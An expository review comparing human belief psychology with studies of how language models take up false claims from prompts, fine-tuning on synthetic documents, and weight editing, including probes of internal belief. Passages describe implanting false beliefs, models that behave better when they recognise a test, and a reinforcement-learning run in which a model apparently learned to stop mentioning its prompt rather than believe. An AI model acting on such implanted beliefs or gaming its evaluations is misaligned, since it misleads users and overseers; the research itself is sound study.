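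Hugo Mercier, one of the six, extended the argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He thinks people's main mistake is rejecting too much. On his account, humans at first responded conservatively to what others said, and became more open as they got better at weighing arguments and judging sources. Someone too tired or busy to use these newer abilities should therefore fall back on her existing opinions and become stubborn, whereas Gilbert would expect her to become gullible. They could both be partly right, because Gilbert's participants had no opinions about twyrins or the criminals to fall back on. Mercier's prediction seems better for a professional baker who hears about 450 °F while counting eggs, because he already has an opinion about cakes.

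### After a retraction

A person may still use a claim after checking and rejecting it, even if they remember rejecting it. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert showed this in 1994 with a story about a warehouse fire, which participants read as a series of short reports. An early report said that a closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. A later one said that the closet had been empty. When asked to explain features of the fire, such as the explosions, many participants mentioned the paint and gas, even though they could recall the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It was smaller when the reports supplied another cause, such as evidence of arson.

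*The psychological drivers of misinformation belief and its resistance to correction* (2022), a review by Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, reports that corrections usually reduce people's reliance on false information but often don't end it. Suppose people read that paint caused a fire, and later that there was no paint. One explanation for their continued reliance on the claim is that they don't fit the correction into their understanding of the event, because without the paint the fire has no cause. Another is that they remember both the claim and the correction, but a question about explosions brings the claim to mind more easily.

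Some continued influence may also be reasonable. A reader can wonder why anyone reported paint in an empty closet, and still think it might have been there. The effect also doesn't show whether Descartes or Spinoza was right. Johnson and Seifert's participants had good reason to believe the first report when they read it, so they had trouble giving up a belief, however they had formed it.

### What to measure in a machine

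These experiments measure different things, which anyone comparing people with language models has to keep separate: whether someone has registered a claim well enough to repeat it, whether she has marked it as true or false, and whether she uses it when she reasons. The Hopi test measured marking, and the prison sentences measured use. Johnson and Seifert measured both in the same people and found that someone could mark a claim as false and still use it in her reasoning.

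If a model's prompt contains the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, followed by a note that this is wrong, researchers can ask the model what it read about cakes to see whether it registered the claim. They can use a direct question or a probe to see how it marked the claim, and check any oven code it writes to see whether it uses the figure.

Two differences make the comparison harder. Johnson and Seifert's participants had to remember the correction, but a model still has it in its context when it answers, so ordinary forgetting is less likely to explain a mistake. Gilbert's tone also has no obvious equivalent, because a model passes every token through the same layers however much else is in the prompt. Researchers can stop a model from reasoning in writing before it answers, which removes a chance to check the claim. But if it then answered "450", that wouldn't show that it had believed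 the claim on reading it, just as a wrong answer about twyrins doesn't show that a student had.

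## A fact stated once in a prompt and a fact trained into the weights

A model might take up a claim thoroughly or only superficially, whether the claim reaches it through its prompt or its weights. To measure this, Slocum and colleagues gave 24 false claims, usually one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in each of three ways: prompting, training and editing the weights directly. Belief depth is their term for how closely an implanted claim resembles ordinary learned knowledge. They judged it by how well the model uses the claim in related tasks (generality), how well the claim survives challenge (robustness) and how the model represents it internally.

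### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims by how badly they conflict with what the model already knows.

| Grade | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from their constitution in 2022 |
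| Event after the training data ends | 5 | The US never imposed the tariffs it announced in April 2025 |

The cake claim is in the egregious group. Besides using the wrong temperature, professional bakers supposedly use frozen butter and add vanilla extract, olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter. For every claim, the researchers used a several-paragraph description of a world where it is true, which helps settle what else would have to change. If gravity followed a different law, for instance, a year might be shorter.

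For the prompting method, Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. The model therefore got a much stronger case for 450 °F than it would from a user's passing remark. The editing method, AlphaEdit, searches for the layer that links a subject to a fact about it and overwrites the link, so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450 °F. The training method was the synthetic document fine-tuning described earlier.

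### Using the claim

To measure generality, Slocum and colleagues used the tasks about oven code, bakery safety and maintenance budgets, and similar tasks for the other claims. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false world or the real one, and the researchers left out responses too vague to classify.

The prompted and trained models both used the false claims at high rates, although they used egregious claims less often in practical tasks such as writing code. The model edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to use the claims. Its output often reflected one consequence of a claim but not the others, perhaps because AlphaEdit works on short statements and these claims were whole stories. The trained models were trained on the claims only in English, but they gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

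On this measure, telling a model something works about as well as training it, but one set of responses suggests that the measure overstates the effect of prompting. The false claim was that traders unconsciously prefer prices that fit the Fibonacci sequence. The task was to estimate the yearly income of graduate programmes that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The trained model cited the theory as a cause of demand and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the theory, but its estimate was $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the edited model, which ignored the theory. A judge looking for signs of the false claim would find them in the prompted model's response, even though the theory had little visible effect on the estimate. This is only one example, but a human analyst might likewise mention a boss's favourite theory in a report without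 letting it change the estimate.

### Under challenge

The differences were much larger when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. In one test, they used a system prompt to tell the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The trained model's answers barely changed, but the prompted model abandoned many of its claims. Asked about the Kansas vote, the trained model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly answered that voters had defeated it.

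In another test, the models had to find the error in a passage that assumed the claim. The trained models usually missed it, except when the claim was egregious. In a third test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions it led to. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while trained ones tended to argue back with details from the invented world.

More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on six of the claims and had it write out up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model switched positions partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one case about cakes, it wrote that 350 °F is the common advice but still ended up with 450 °F.

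The egregious claims were the main exception. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The best predictor of success was the probability the model gave to the false answer before this training, which accounted for about 60% of the variation on most measures. Training overrides weak knowledge more easily than strong knowledge, as one would expect if the model were weighing the new documents against what it had already learned.

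Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the trained models might only be pretending. They told a model without this training to pretend that a claim was true, and it did so convincingly on ordinary questions. But in situations where the false answer would cause real harm, it gave that answer much less often than the trained model did, at least for subtle claims and for events before the training data ended.

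Even the trained models' belief in the false claims fell substantially when a web search appeared to return a detailed account of the truth. But a search result supporting the false claim similarly raised belief in it in the original model, which had previously believed the truth. Slocum and colleagues conclude that authoritative text in the context sways these models in either direction, so the fall in the trained models' belief doesn't show that they had believed the truth all along.

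They interpret the prompted model's retreat differently, as a sign that its underlying belief had never changed, but the retreat alone doesn't show that. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.8 that cakes bake at 450 °F and another has 0.999, and both hear an objection that should divide their odds by ten. The first goes from odds of 4:1 to 0.4:1, which is a credence of 0.29. The second goes from 999:1 to about 100:1, or 0.99. Both believed the claim before the objection, but only the second still does. A model with a persuasive prompt that contradicts its pre-training may be in the first person's position. Telling the model that it has recently learned something false also gives it a reason to doubt the odd claim in its prompt, since that is the most obvious candidate.

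### What the probes found

If the prompted model had kept its old belief, a probe might find it. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on 200 ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the false claims and the facts those claims replaced. An implanted claim counted as a success when the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

For most claims, apart from the most egregious, a standard probe gave the same reading after one persuasive prompt as after fine-tuning. This is evidence against the idea that the prompted model still represented the truth internally. But when the researchers told the models to scrutinise their beliefs, the reading fell further in the prompted model than in the trained one, so the prompted model's internal state, like its answers, was easier to reverse.

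In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues checked whether any probe could tell implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 topics on which it had received no extra training. They then trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed every one about events after the training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before.

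The difference these probes detect may not be disbelief. One probe relied partly on features of the activations that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which might mean that the model treats the claims as imaginary. It also relied on features that respond to things being normal or conventional. The training documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have been detecting their tone.

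### One model for any stated fact

Fine-tuning a new model for every claim takes a lot of work. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to build a single model that would believe whatever its prompt stated. They want it mainly for safety testing, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. If a sentence in the prompt could convince the model that the situation was real, the test would be more informative.

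Sutradhar and Roger started with Qwen3-8B and used other language models to write false claims and several hundred documents about each. In each training example, they put a claim in the prompt, inside a tag labelled "facts", and followed it with one of the documents about that claim. They trained the model to predict only the document, so it learned to continue as though the claim in the tag were true. They then put new claims in the tag.

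The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the claim and never mention the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 0.09. When it followed a claim, it usually added something like "the provided facts state that". In a separate experiment with 80 claims, it followed the claim in 30% of responses but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%.

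The belief rate for new claims rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and to 0.86 after 10,000. An appendix gives lower rates for responses that don't cite the prompt, about 0.54 after 100 claims and 0.76 after 4,000. In the same appendix, the rate for 50 claims from two public collections rose from about 0.16 to about 0.6. So the model learned something that carried over to claims from other sources, but it did best on claims written by the same generator as its training data.

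For most kinds of claim, this model used the stated claim in inferences and estimates nearly as often as a model trained on that claim alone. It cited the prompt more often in practical tasks. It also did worse with claims about recent events, because it had no information about those events and attributed the claims to the prompt. After training, Qwen3.6-27B, the largest model in the study, followed the stated claim in about 90% of its responses, but at most 20% of its responses followed the claim without citing the prompt.

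Belief was also weaker under push-back. Sutradhar and Roger asked the model whether the claim was accurate, then asked it to reconsider, and finally told it that authoritative references stated the opposite. The trained model asserted the claim throughout in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models each trained on a single claim did so more often than either.

But training on a single claim also made models more likely to judge invented things real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including some they had invented, such as a mineral called orrenite and a river called the Ondari. On average, the original Qwen3-8B gave the invented things a probability of about 0.01 of being real. The single-claim models gave them 0.34, and the model trained on many claims gave them 0.12. A person who came to believe a wrong oven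 temperature would not normally start to believe in a river she had never heard of.

### Reading disbelief from the activations

Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for signs of disbelief inside the models. It translates the activations in a middle layer into the words they would tend to make the model produce. The lens uses a fixed conversion for each layer, which approximates how changes in that layer affect the model's final layer.

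They counted how many of the ten strongest words at each point were words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", or Chinese equivalents. Just after the original model read a claim in the tag, the average count was 0.53 if the claim was false and 0.01 if it was true. In the model trained on many claims, it was about 0.01 for both. In a model trained on one false claim, it was 0.01 for that claim and 0.32 for other false claims. So the original model represents the stated claim as false, and training on a claim almost removes the sign of this for that claim.

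Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model, in case training had changed the activations so much that the original lens no longer worked, and got the same results. But when they put ordinary false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the count was also much lower in the trained models, about 0.3 compared with 1.74 in the original model. Training seems to have made the model less suspicious of its prompt in general, not only of claims in the tag.

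They then added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. This raised the belief rate further, and the model now held its position under push-back in 55% of conversations. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that the reward used almost the same test as their main measure of belief, so the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claims any more than before.

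Their failed attempts show how easily this happens. One version of the reward gave some credit for indirect references to the prompt. The model then followed the claim 95% of the time, but when it did so on direct questions, it cited the prompt in 78 to 93% of its responses. In another run, with larger adjustments at each step, the model almost stopped reasoning in writing and scored a perfect belief rate of 1. The lens readings are useful here because the training never rewarded them. In the final model, claims with more signs of disbelief were also less likely to survive push-back. This relationship was absent before the reinforcement learning.

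### Whether the original model accepts without believing

Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B looks much like a lawyer who assumes her client is innocent for the length of a trial. It sometimes reasons from the stated claim, identifies its source, shows internal signs of disbelief, and returns to its old answer once the prompt is removed. This fits Soter's account of acceptance, in which the original belief survives. Mere compliance would explain less, because the model sometimes uses the claim in inferences that nobody spelled out.

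The evidence for this reading is weaker than it looks. In the experiment with 80 claims, the original model failed to follow the claim in 70% of responses, which is too often to count as acceptance in any useful sense. The readings just after the tag are averages over many claims, including ones the model went on to reject. Sutradhar and Roger also took readings while the models answered, but when they tested the original model with a false claim, they fed it text that the trained model had written. Neither set of readings shows that the original model flags a claim as false in the same responses where it follows it. To show acceptance, researchers would need to take readings from those responses alone.

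The 0.6% figure for push-back has a similar problem. Sutradhar and Roger counted a conversation as a success only if the model asserted the claim in its first answer, and the first question asked whether the claim was accurate. Many of the failures may therefore have been immediate rejections. A model that accepted a claim for the sake of a task could properly reject it when asked about its accuracy.

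Citing the prompt isn't good evidence against belief either. A woman who says "my doctor told me I'm allergic to penicillin" believes she is allergic, and cites her doctor because a doctor is a good source. Sutradhar and Roger's rule would count her answer as a failure to believe. The rule suits their purpose, which is to make a stated claim look like something the model already knew, but it isn't a good test of whether the model believes what it has read.

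The two sets of internal readings also differ. Slocum and colleagues' probes usually classified prompted claims as true, while the Jacobian lens showed signs that Qwen3-8B took them to be false. Both results could be right, because the experiments differed in so many ways. Slocum and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model with the best of 20 persuasive prompts, while the lens experiment used a much smaller model with a single bare sentence. They applied the probe to an answer the model might give, whereas the lens picked up words that were readily available to the model as it read or wrote. Someone who has just changed her mind about ovens might still think of the word "wrong", because she knows that everyone else would say it.

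Some of Llama's behaviour therefore fits acceptance without belief better than Qwen3-8B's does. Given a persuasive prompt, Llama used the false claims in its work but dropped many of them when asked to. But a weak, short-lived belief would also explain most of these results.

### When the prompt contradicts memory

Most conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory are more mundane, such as a search result that names the wrong director for a film. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, describes two earlier results that seem to contradict each other. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that models ignored a contradictory passage about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that models changed their answers to match one about 96% of the time. Longpre's group had swapped one name for another in existing passages, so the remaining details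 still fitted the original person. Xie's group used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer. Jeripity Venkata thinks this difference in quality explains the gap.

In a new experiment, Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, asked five models 450 questions about subjects such as films and books, and put one sentence asserting a wrong answer before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These models are much newer than Llama 3.3, so readily adopting a stated claim isn't limited to older or smaller models.

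When a model had already given its own answer and then read that a new source disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84% for GPT-5.5. In this version, all five models were more likely to resist on well-known subjects. Llama 4 Maverick followed the wrong sentence 84.6% of the time for the most obscure third of the subjects, but only 53.8% for the best known. This is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule, since a reader should be slower to give up something she has seen confirmed many times. For an obscure film, a model may have no reliable answer to begin with.

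The wording of the task had the largest effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, they followed the wrong sentence almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed the wrong sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. A model that follows the sentence under one instruction and gives its trained answer under the other still has that answer, so the sentence hasn't replaced it, and "acceptance" describes this better than "belief". The word fits a model near the 71% end less well, because it often gave the new answer even when asked for its own knowledge.

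*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that, across models, facts that change over time or that people dispute were the hardest to override with a contrary text. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than its subject's popularity did. One might expect the opposite for facts that change, such as who is prime minister, because a recent document is likely to be more accurate. Jeripity Venkata found no effect of this kind when using the number of edits to a subject's database entry as the measure. But the directors and authors in that experiment rarely change, so the number of edits may have reflected only how active the editors were.

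Other researchers have looked for where in a model this choice happens. Some attention heads seem to carry information from the context, and others to recall what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly, so altering a single head may not control the outcome reliably. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, had more success with a direction in the main stream of activations. Steering along it shifted models between the answer in the context and the one in memory. They found the direction using simple factual conflicts, but in four families of models it also worked when the models had to use retrieved documents, stored memories or new rules.

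If models normally use this direction, much of what looks like a change of belief about cakes or film directors could be a change in how much the model relies on its prompt. A single setting would then affect its answers on every subject, while its knowledge stayed the same. People do something similar when they follow a foreign recipe exactly without changing their own opinions about baking. But the steering results show only that the direction can control whether a model answers from its prompt or its training, and models may normally use some other mechanism.

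### Hearing something once

A woman whose doctor tells her once that she is allergic to penicillin may still refuse the drug twenty years later and remember who warned her. People also remember some facts after forgetting where they learned them. Most people know that spiders have eight legs, but few could say who taught them that.

People can also follow an instruction without learning anything from it. If a head chef tells a cook to bake tonight's cakes at 450 °F, the cook can do so and still set his own oven to 350 °F at home. His choice at home shows whether the chef persuaded him or only gave him an order. We can't run the same test on a model by removing its prompt, because that removes the information along with the order. System prompts also mix information with orders, since developers train models to obey them and then put facts in them, so it is hard to tell whether a model follows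 a stated fact because it trusts the source or because it treats the fact as part of its instructions.

While a claim is in the context, its source can be there too, and the original Qwen3-8B usually named it. A trained claim is more like the fact about spiders. Slocum and colleagues asked trained models to identify the false information they had recently learned. Models trained with the final version of the method could almost never do so in a single answer. Models trained with a cruder version sometimes named the claim, but they did so about as often when asked what true information they had recently learned, so the subject was prominent without being marked as false.

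The reputation of a source matters to people when they first hear a claim, but it had little effect on this training. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the results were about the same. Even a notice at the top of each document saying that its contents were false weakened belief only in the egregious claims, although the models could recognise from the notice, when asked directly, that the documents were unreliable. The researchers did prevent belief by training the model on conversations in which an instruction told it to pretend that the claim was true. Once they removed that instruction, the model no longer acted on the claim.

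A person who remembers where she learned a claim can reconsider it if the source proves unreliable. If she has forgotten the source, she may defend the claim with whatever comes to mind, as the trained models did. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model, based on OLMo-2-7B, on the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When told in a question that Apple's own history puts its founding in Cupertino in 1976, the model attributed the discrepancy to an invented 2006 rebranding campaign. The woman with the allergy formed a lasting belief after one conversation with her doctor, whereas Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim.

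## What repetition does to people and to models

Suppose a woman puts the odds of the 450 °F claim at 1:9, then hears it from three bakers who each tested it in a separate kitchen. If each baker is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false, her odds become 1:9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64:9, a credence of about 0.88. Now suppose that only one baker tested it, and two newspapers reprinted his column. If the newspapers would have done so whether or not he was right, her odds should rise only to 4:9, a credence of about 0.31, however many reprints she reads.

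*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a story in his newspaper and buys a second copy to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on the same wire report would be slightly better evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but not as good as two reporters working separately. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much evidence such partly dependent reports provide. In its set-up, each report is right 65% of the time and three reports from one source agree. The strength of their combined evidence depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

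| Correlation between reports | Worth in independent reports | Credence, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 0.65 |

A reader often can't tell which row applies. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule using only the reports' content and reliability can get both copies and independent reports right, because the two can look identical. The problem is common in practice. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Their text-matching program missed every article that a language model had reworded, so the true share of copies is probably higher.

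### The illusory truth effect in people

People tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen or heard it before, even without any evidence for it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) describes the 1977 experiment in which Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated it. College students rated the validity of 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated in later sessions and others appeared only once. The students gave higher ratings to the repeated ones, whether they were true or false.

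*CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010), which found that repetition has a medium-sized effect on how true people rate a statement. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised ratings even for statements that contradicted what the participants knew. Hassan and Barber (2021) found that ratings keep rising with further repetitions, but by smaller amounts, with the largest increase at the second encounter. Under Bayes' rule, ratings should not rise after the first encounter if the later ones are mere copies.

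The usual explanation is fluency. A sentence is easier to process the second time, and people take this ease as a sign that the sentence is true. This habit is reasonable if people hear true things more often than any particular falsehood, but it also lets anyone make a claim more believable by repeating it.

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, review two limits on the effect. It gets weaker as more time passes between the first encounter and the rating. It also disappears if people judge whether the statement is true when they first see it. So a woman who stops to ask herself whether cakes really bake at 450 °F may be protected when she hears it again. (She might also just remember her first answer and repeat it.)

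### Five news feeds

Griffin and colleagues then compared 1,000 people with 1,000 participants simulated by text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model that is no longer available. Each participant rated 32 statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome", for truth, interest, importance or cheerfulness. They then rated a second set of 32, half of which they had already seen. On a six-point scale, having seen a statement before raised a middling truth rating by 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in the model.

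The other three ratings help show whether this effect is specific to truth. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc described the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like things because they are familiar. If repetition makes a statement seem more important and interesting as well as truer, familiarity may be raising ratings in general. In Griffin's study, repetition raised only the truth ratings, in both people and the model.

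Neither people nor the model showed any effect when the first rating had also been for truth. The second prompt reminded the model of its earlier ratings, though, so it could have matched people just by copying them. The model's starting ratings were also sometimes very different from people's. For example, it rated "Spiders have exactly six legs" as definitely true.

Bouleimen and colleagues used the same 100 statements to test four newer models. They told each model that it was a user of X, formerly Twitter, and showed it five news feeds in a row, each with four posts. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The model could reshare a post, comment on it or ignore it. In the same conversation, it then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or cheerfulness.

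The researchers used ten different sets of surrounding posts for each statement and repeated every run three times. They also tested three of the models at two settings for how random the answers were, which made no difference. They collected 336,000 ratings in total. The table shows how many points the rating changed when a statement was repeated.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Cheerfulness |
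|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Gemma shows a clear illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's results to mere exposure, since its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell, which fits neither explanation. GPT-5-nano rated repeated posts as less interesting but no truer, which is the right response when repetition adds no new evidence.

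The labels for Gemma and Qwen depend on comparing points on different scales, and there is no reason to think that a one-point rise in rated truth is the same size as a one-point rise in rated cheerfulness. Whatever the cause, repetition raised Qwen's truth ratings by one point, slightly more than Gemma's, so someone worried about misinformation should be equally worried about both models.

The design also leaves open what caused the rise. The repeated statement had appeared five times and the new ones never, so the first appearance alone could have caused the whole rise. The models had also reacted to the posts, and a model that has just reshared a post may rate it highly because that is consistent with resharing it. In one run that Bouleimen and colleagues print, the model ignored a post about women with unusual colour vision three times, reshared it twice, and later rated it "possibly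 true". The surrounding posts also accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the statements themselves.

All four models are small, and larger ones may behave differently. The effect also may not last as it does in people. Hasher's students were still influenced after two weeks, while a model that has read five feeds loses access to them when the conversation ends.

### Copies offered as evidence

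Metales and colleagues measured the effect of the first report separately from the effect of later ones. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had no prior knowledge of them, and asked four models whether each claim was true. The models accepted almost none of the claims without a report. The table shows how many they accepted when reports from invented news outlets supported the claims.

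| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

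Llama and Phi-4 treated copies of a report as confirmation. Llama seems to have responded only to the number of outlets, since three copies from a single outlet had no effect. A note saying that all the reports were reprints of one story had no effect on either model. But both accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Prompt length doesn't explain this drop for Phi-4, because three copies mixed with seven unrelated reports worked as well as three alone.

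Gemini 2.5 Pro was more discriminating. Three copies of a report had no significantly different effect from one, while three differently worded reports convinced it every time. But when the note was included, it accepted none of the claims. It should have accepted about 64%, because three reprints of one story provide only as much evidence as one report. It also rejected true claims that came with the same note. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning and didn't use it to count sources.

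The percentages are the share of claims a model called true, not its credence in them. If a model answers "true" whenever its credence is above 0.5, a copy that raises its credence from 0.45 to 0.55 will change its answer to "true". Large jumps in the table could therefore come from small changes in confidence. When Phi-4 was free to answer "unsure", the share of claims it called true still rose from 33% with one report to 96% with three copies, so being forced to choose doesn't fully explain the jump.

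Prior knowledge gave Phi-4 some protection against repeated false claims. When the claims contradicted well-known facts, three copies raised its acceptance only from 7% to 24%. But prior knowledge also made Phi-4 resist legitimate updates to known facts, and it accepted just 20% of them after three copies.

Other experiments also give mixed results. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster (2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's information reversed that preference. But *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models gave exact repetitions much less weight than their response to a single message would predict.

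The strongest models can do the arithmetic when given the necessary facts. Shao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and two smaller models six reports from two sources, and told the models how reliable and how dependent on each other the reports were. They compared the models' answers with the exact Bayesian ones, both when the models were instructed to count each source only once and when they were not.

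When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse. Their average squared error rose by 0.044, equivalent to missing the right probability by about 0.21. That is almost exactly the error built into the rule, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly right. The same instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate with independent reports but more accurate with copies, as expected if it had been counting copies more than once. However, Shao and colleagues told the models how dependent the reports were, so the experiment doesn't show whether Opus or Sol would notice copying by themselves.

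### Repetition in training

Training pushes the weights towards predicting every copy of a sentence, whether or not the copies came from separate sources. *LMEnt* (2025) counted how often facts appeared during pre-training and found, as one would expect, that models recalled frequent facts better. The models also forgot some facts they had learned earlier.

When documents disagree, the frequency of each claim can determine which one a model learns. Slocum and colleagues cite Kang and Choi (2023) as evidence of this. They also cite Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) as suggesting that models can learn during training to favour documents that look trustworthy. Churina and colleagues (2025) continued the pre-training of Qwen 2.5 models on text containing false claims. Metales and colleagues report that the models' answers flipped much more often as the share of false claims grew.

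Frequency can favour the truth even if half the documents are wrong. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that there are often many wrong answers but only one right one. If five cookbooks out of ten give 350 °F and the other five each give a different wrong temperature, a model that matches these frequencies will give 350 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong figure 0.1. The truth loses this advantage when the wrong documents all repeat the same error, as they do in a coordinated falsehood.

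Slocum and colleagues measured how much repetition it takes to implant a false claim in Llama 3.3 70B by fine-tuning it on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 synthetic documents about the claim. The model typically began to assert the claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, though more outlandish claims needed more documents.

The researchers then kept the amount of training fixed but used fewer distinct documents, so the model read each one several times. This had little effect on belief in plausible claims but weakened belief in outlandish ones more. Belief in one outlandish claim fell from 80% when the model read 40,000 documents once each to 50% when it read 2,000 documents twenty times each.

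Slocum and colleagues also tested variety by keeping the total at 40,000 documents and changing how many distinct prompts they used to generate them. When all the documents paraphrased a single description, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions but was much less likely to use the claim in related tasks. Someone who hears a slogan a thousand times may similarly be able to repeat it without being able to apply it. The documents were also more effective at teaching the claim when they agreed with each other and stated it clearly, but making them look more realistic hardly mattered.

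Changing the institutions cited in the documents made little difference, but replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests. This could mean that signs of expertise strengthen the model's belief. However, the rewriting also made many documents more generic, and one of the affected tests itself used highly technical passages.

Metales and colleagues found that removing repeated reports of a lie made little difference to whether a model learned it, but their experiment doesn't show that one reading is enough. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on a simulated stream of news in which each lie about an invented person had one original report and ten copies. The model learned 86% of these lies when it trained on every report and 83% when it trained only on the first, a difference that could be due to chance. However, their procedure stored the claims it had accepted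 and repeatedly mixed some of them into later training, so the model could train on a claim many times even when only its first report was used.

### Long reading and long discussion

Repetition in ordinary use is seldom word for word. A long book or argument expresses the same outlook in many different sentences and usually gives reasons for it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects a model's stated views and its actions.

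In one experiment, two models spent ten rounds debating moral dilemmas and requests that one model would accept and another would refuse for safety reasons. In a second experiment, a model read long political texts, capped at 80,000 words, then answered questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. To measure behaviour, Geng and colleagues gave the models tasks in which each available action implied a position. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a model changed sides.

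| Model | Debate, stated view | Debate, action | Reading, stated view | Reading, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

GPT-5's stated views changed in only 1.7% of cases when it did its own web research on the same topics, so random variation between answers can't explain much of its shift after reading. The other models' stated views also changed less after research than after reading. Geng and colleagues think research had less effect because the research program kept only short excerpts and summaries, so less of the original text reached the model.

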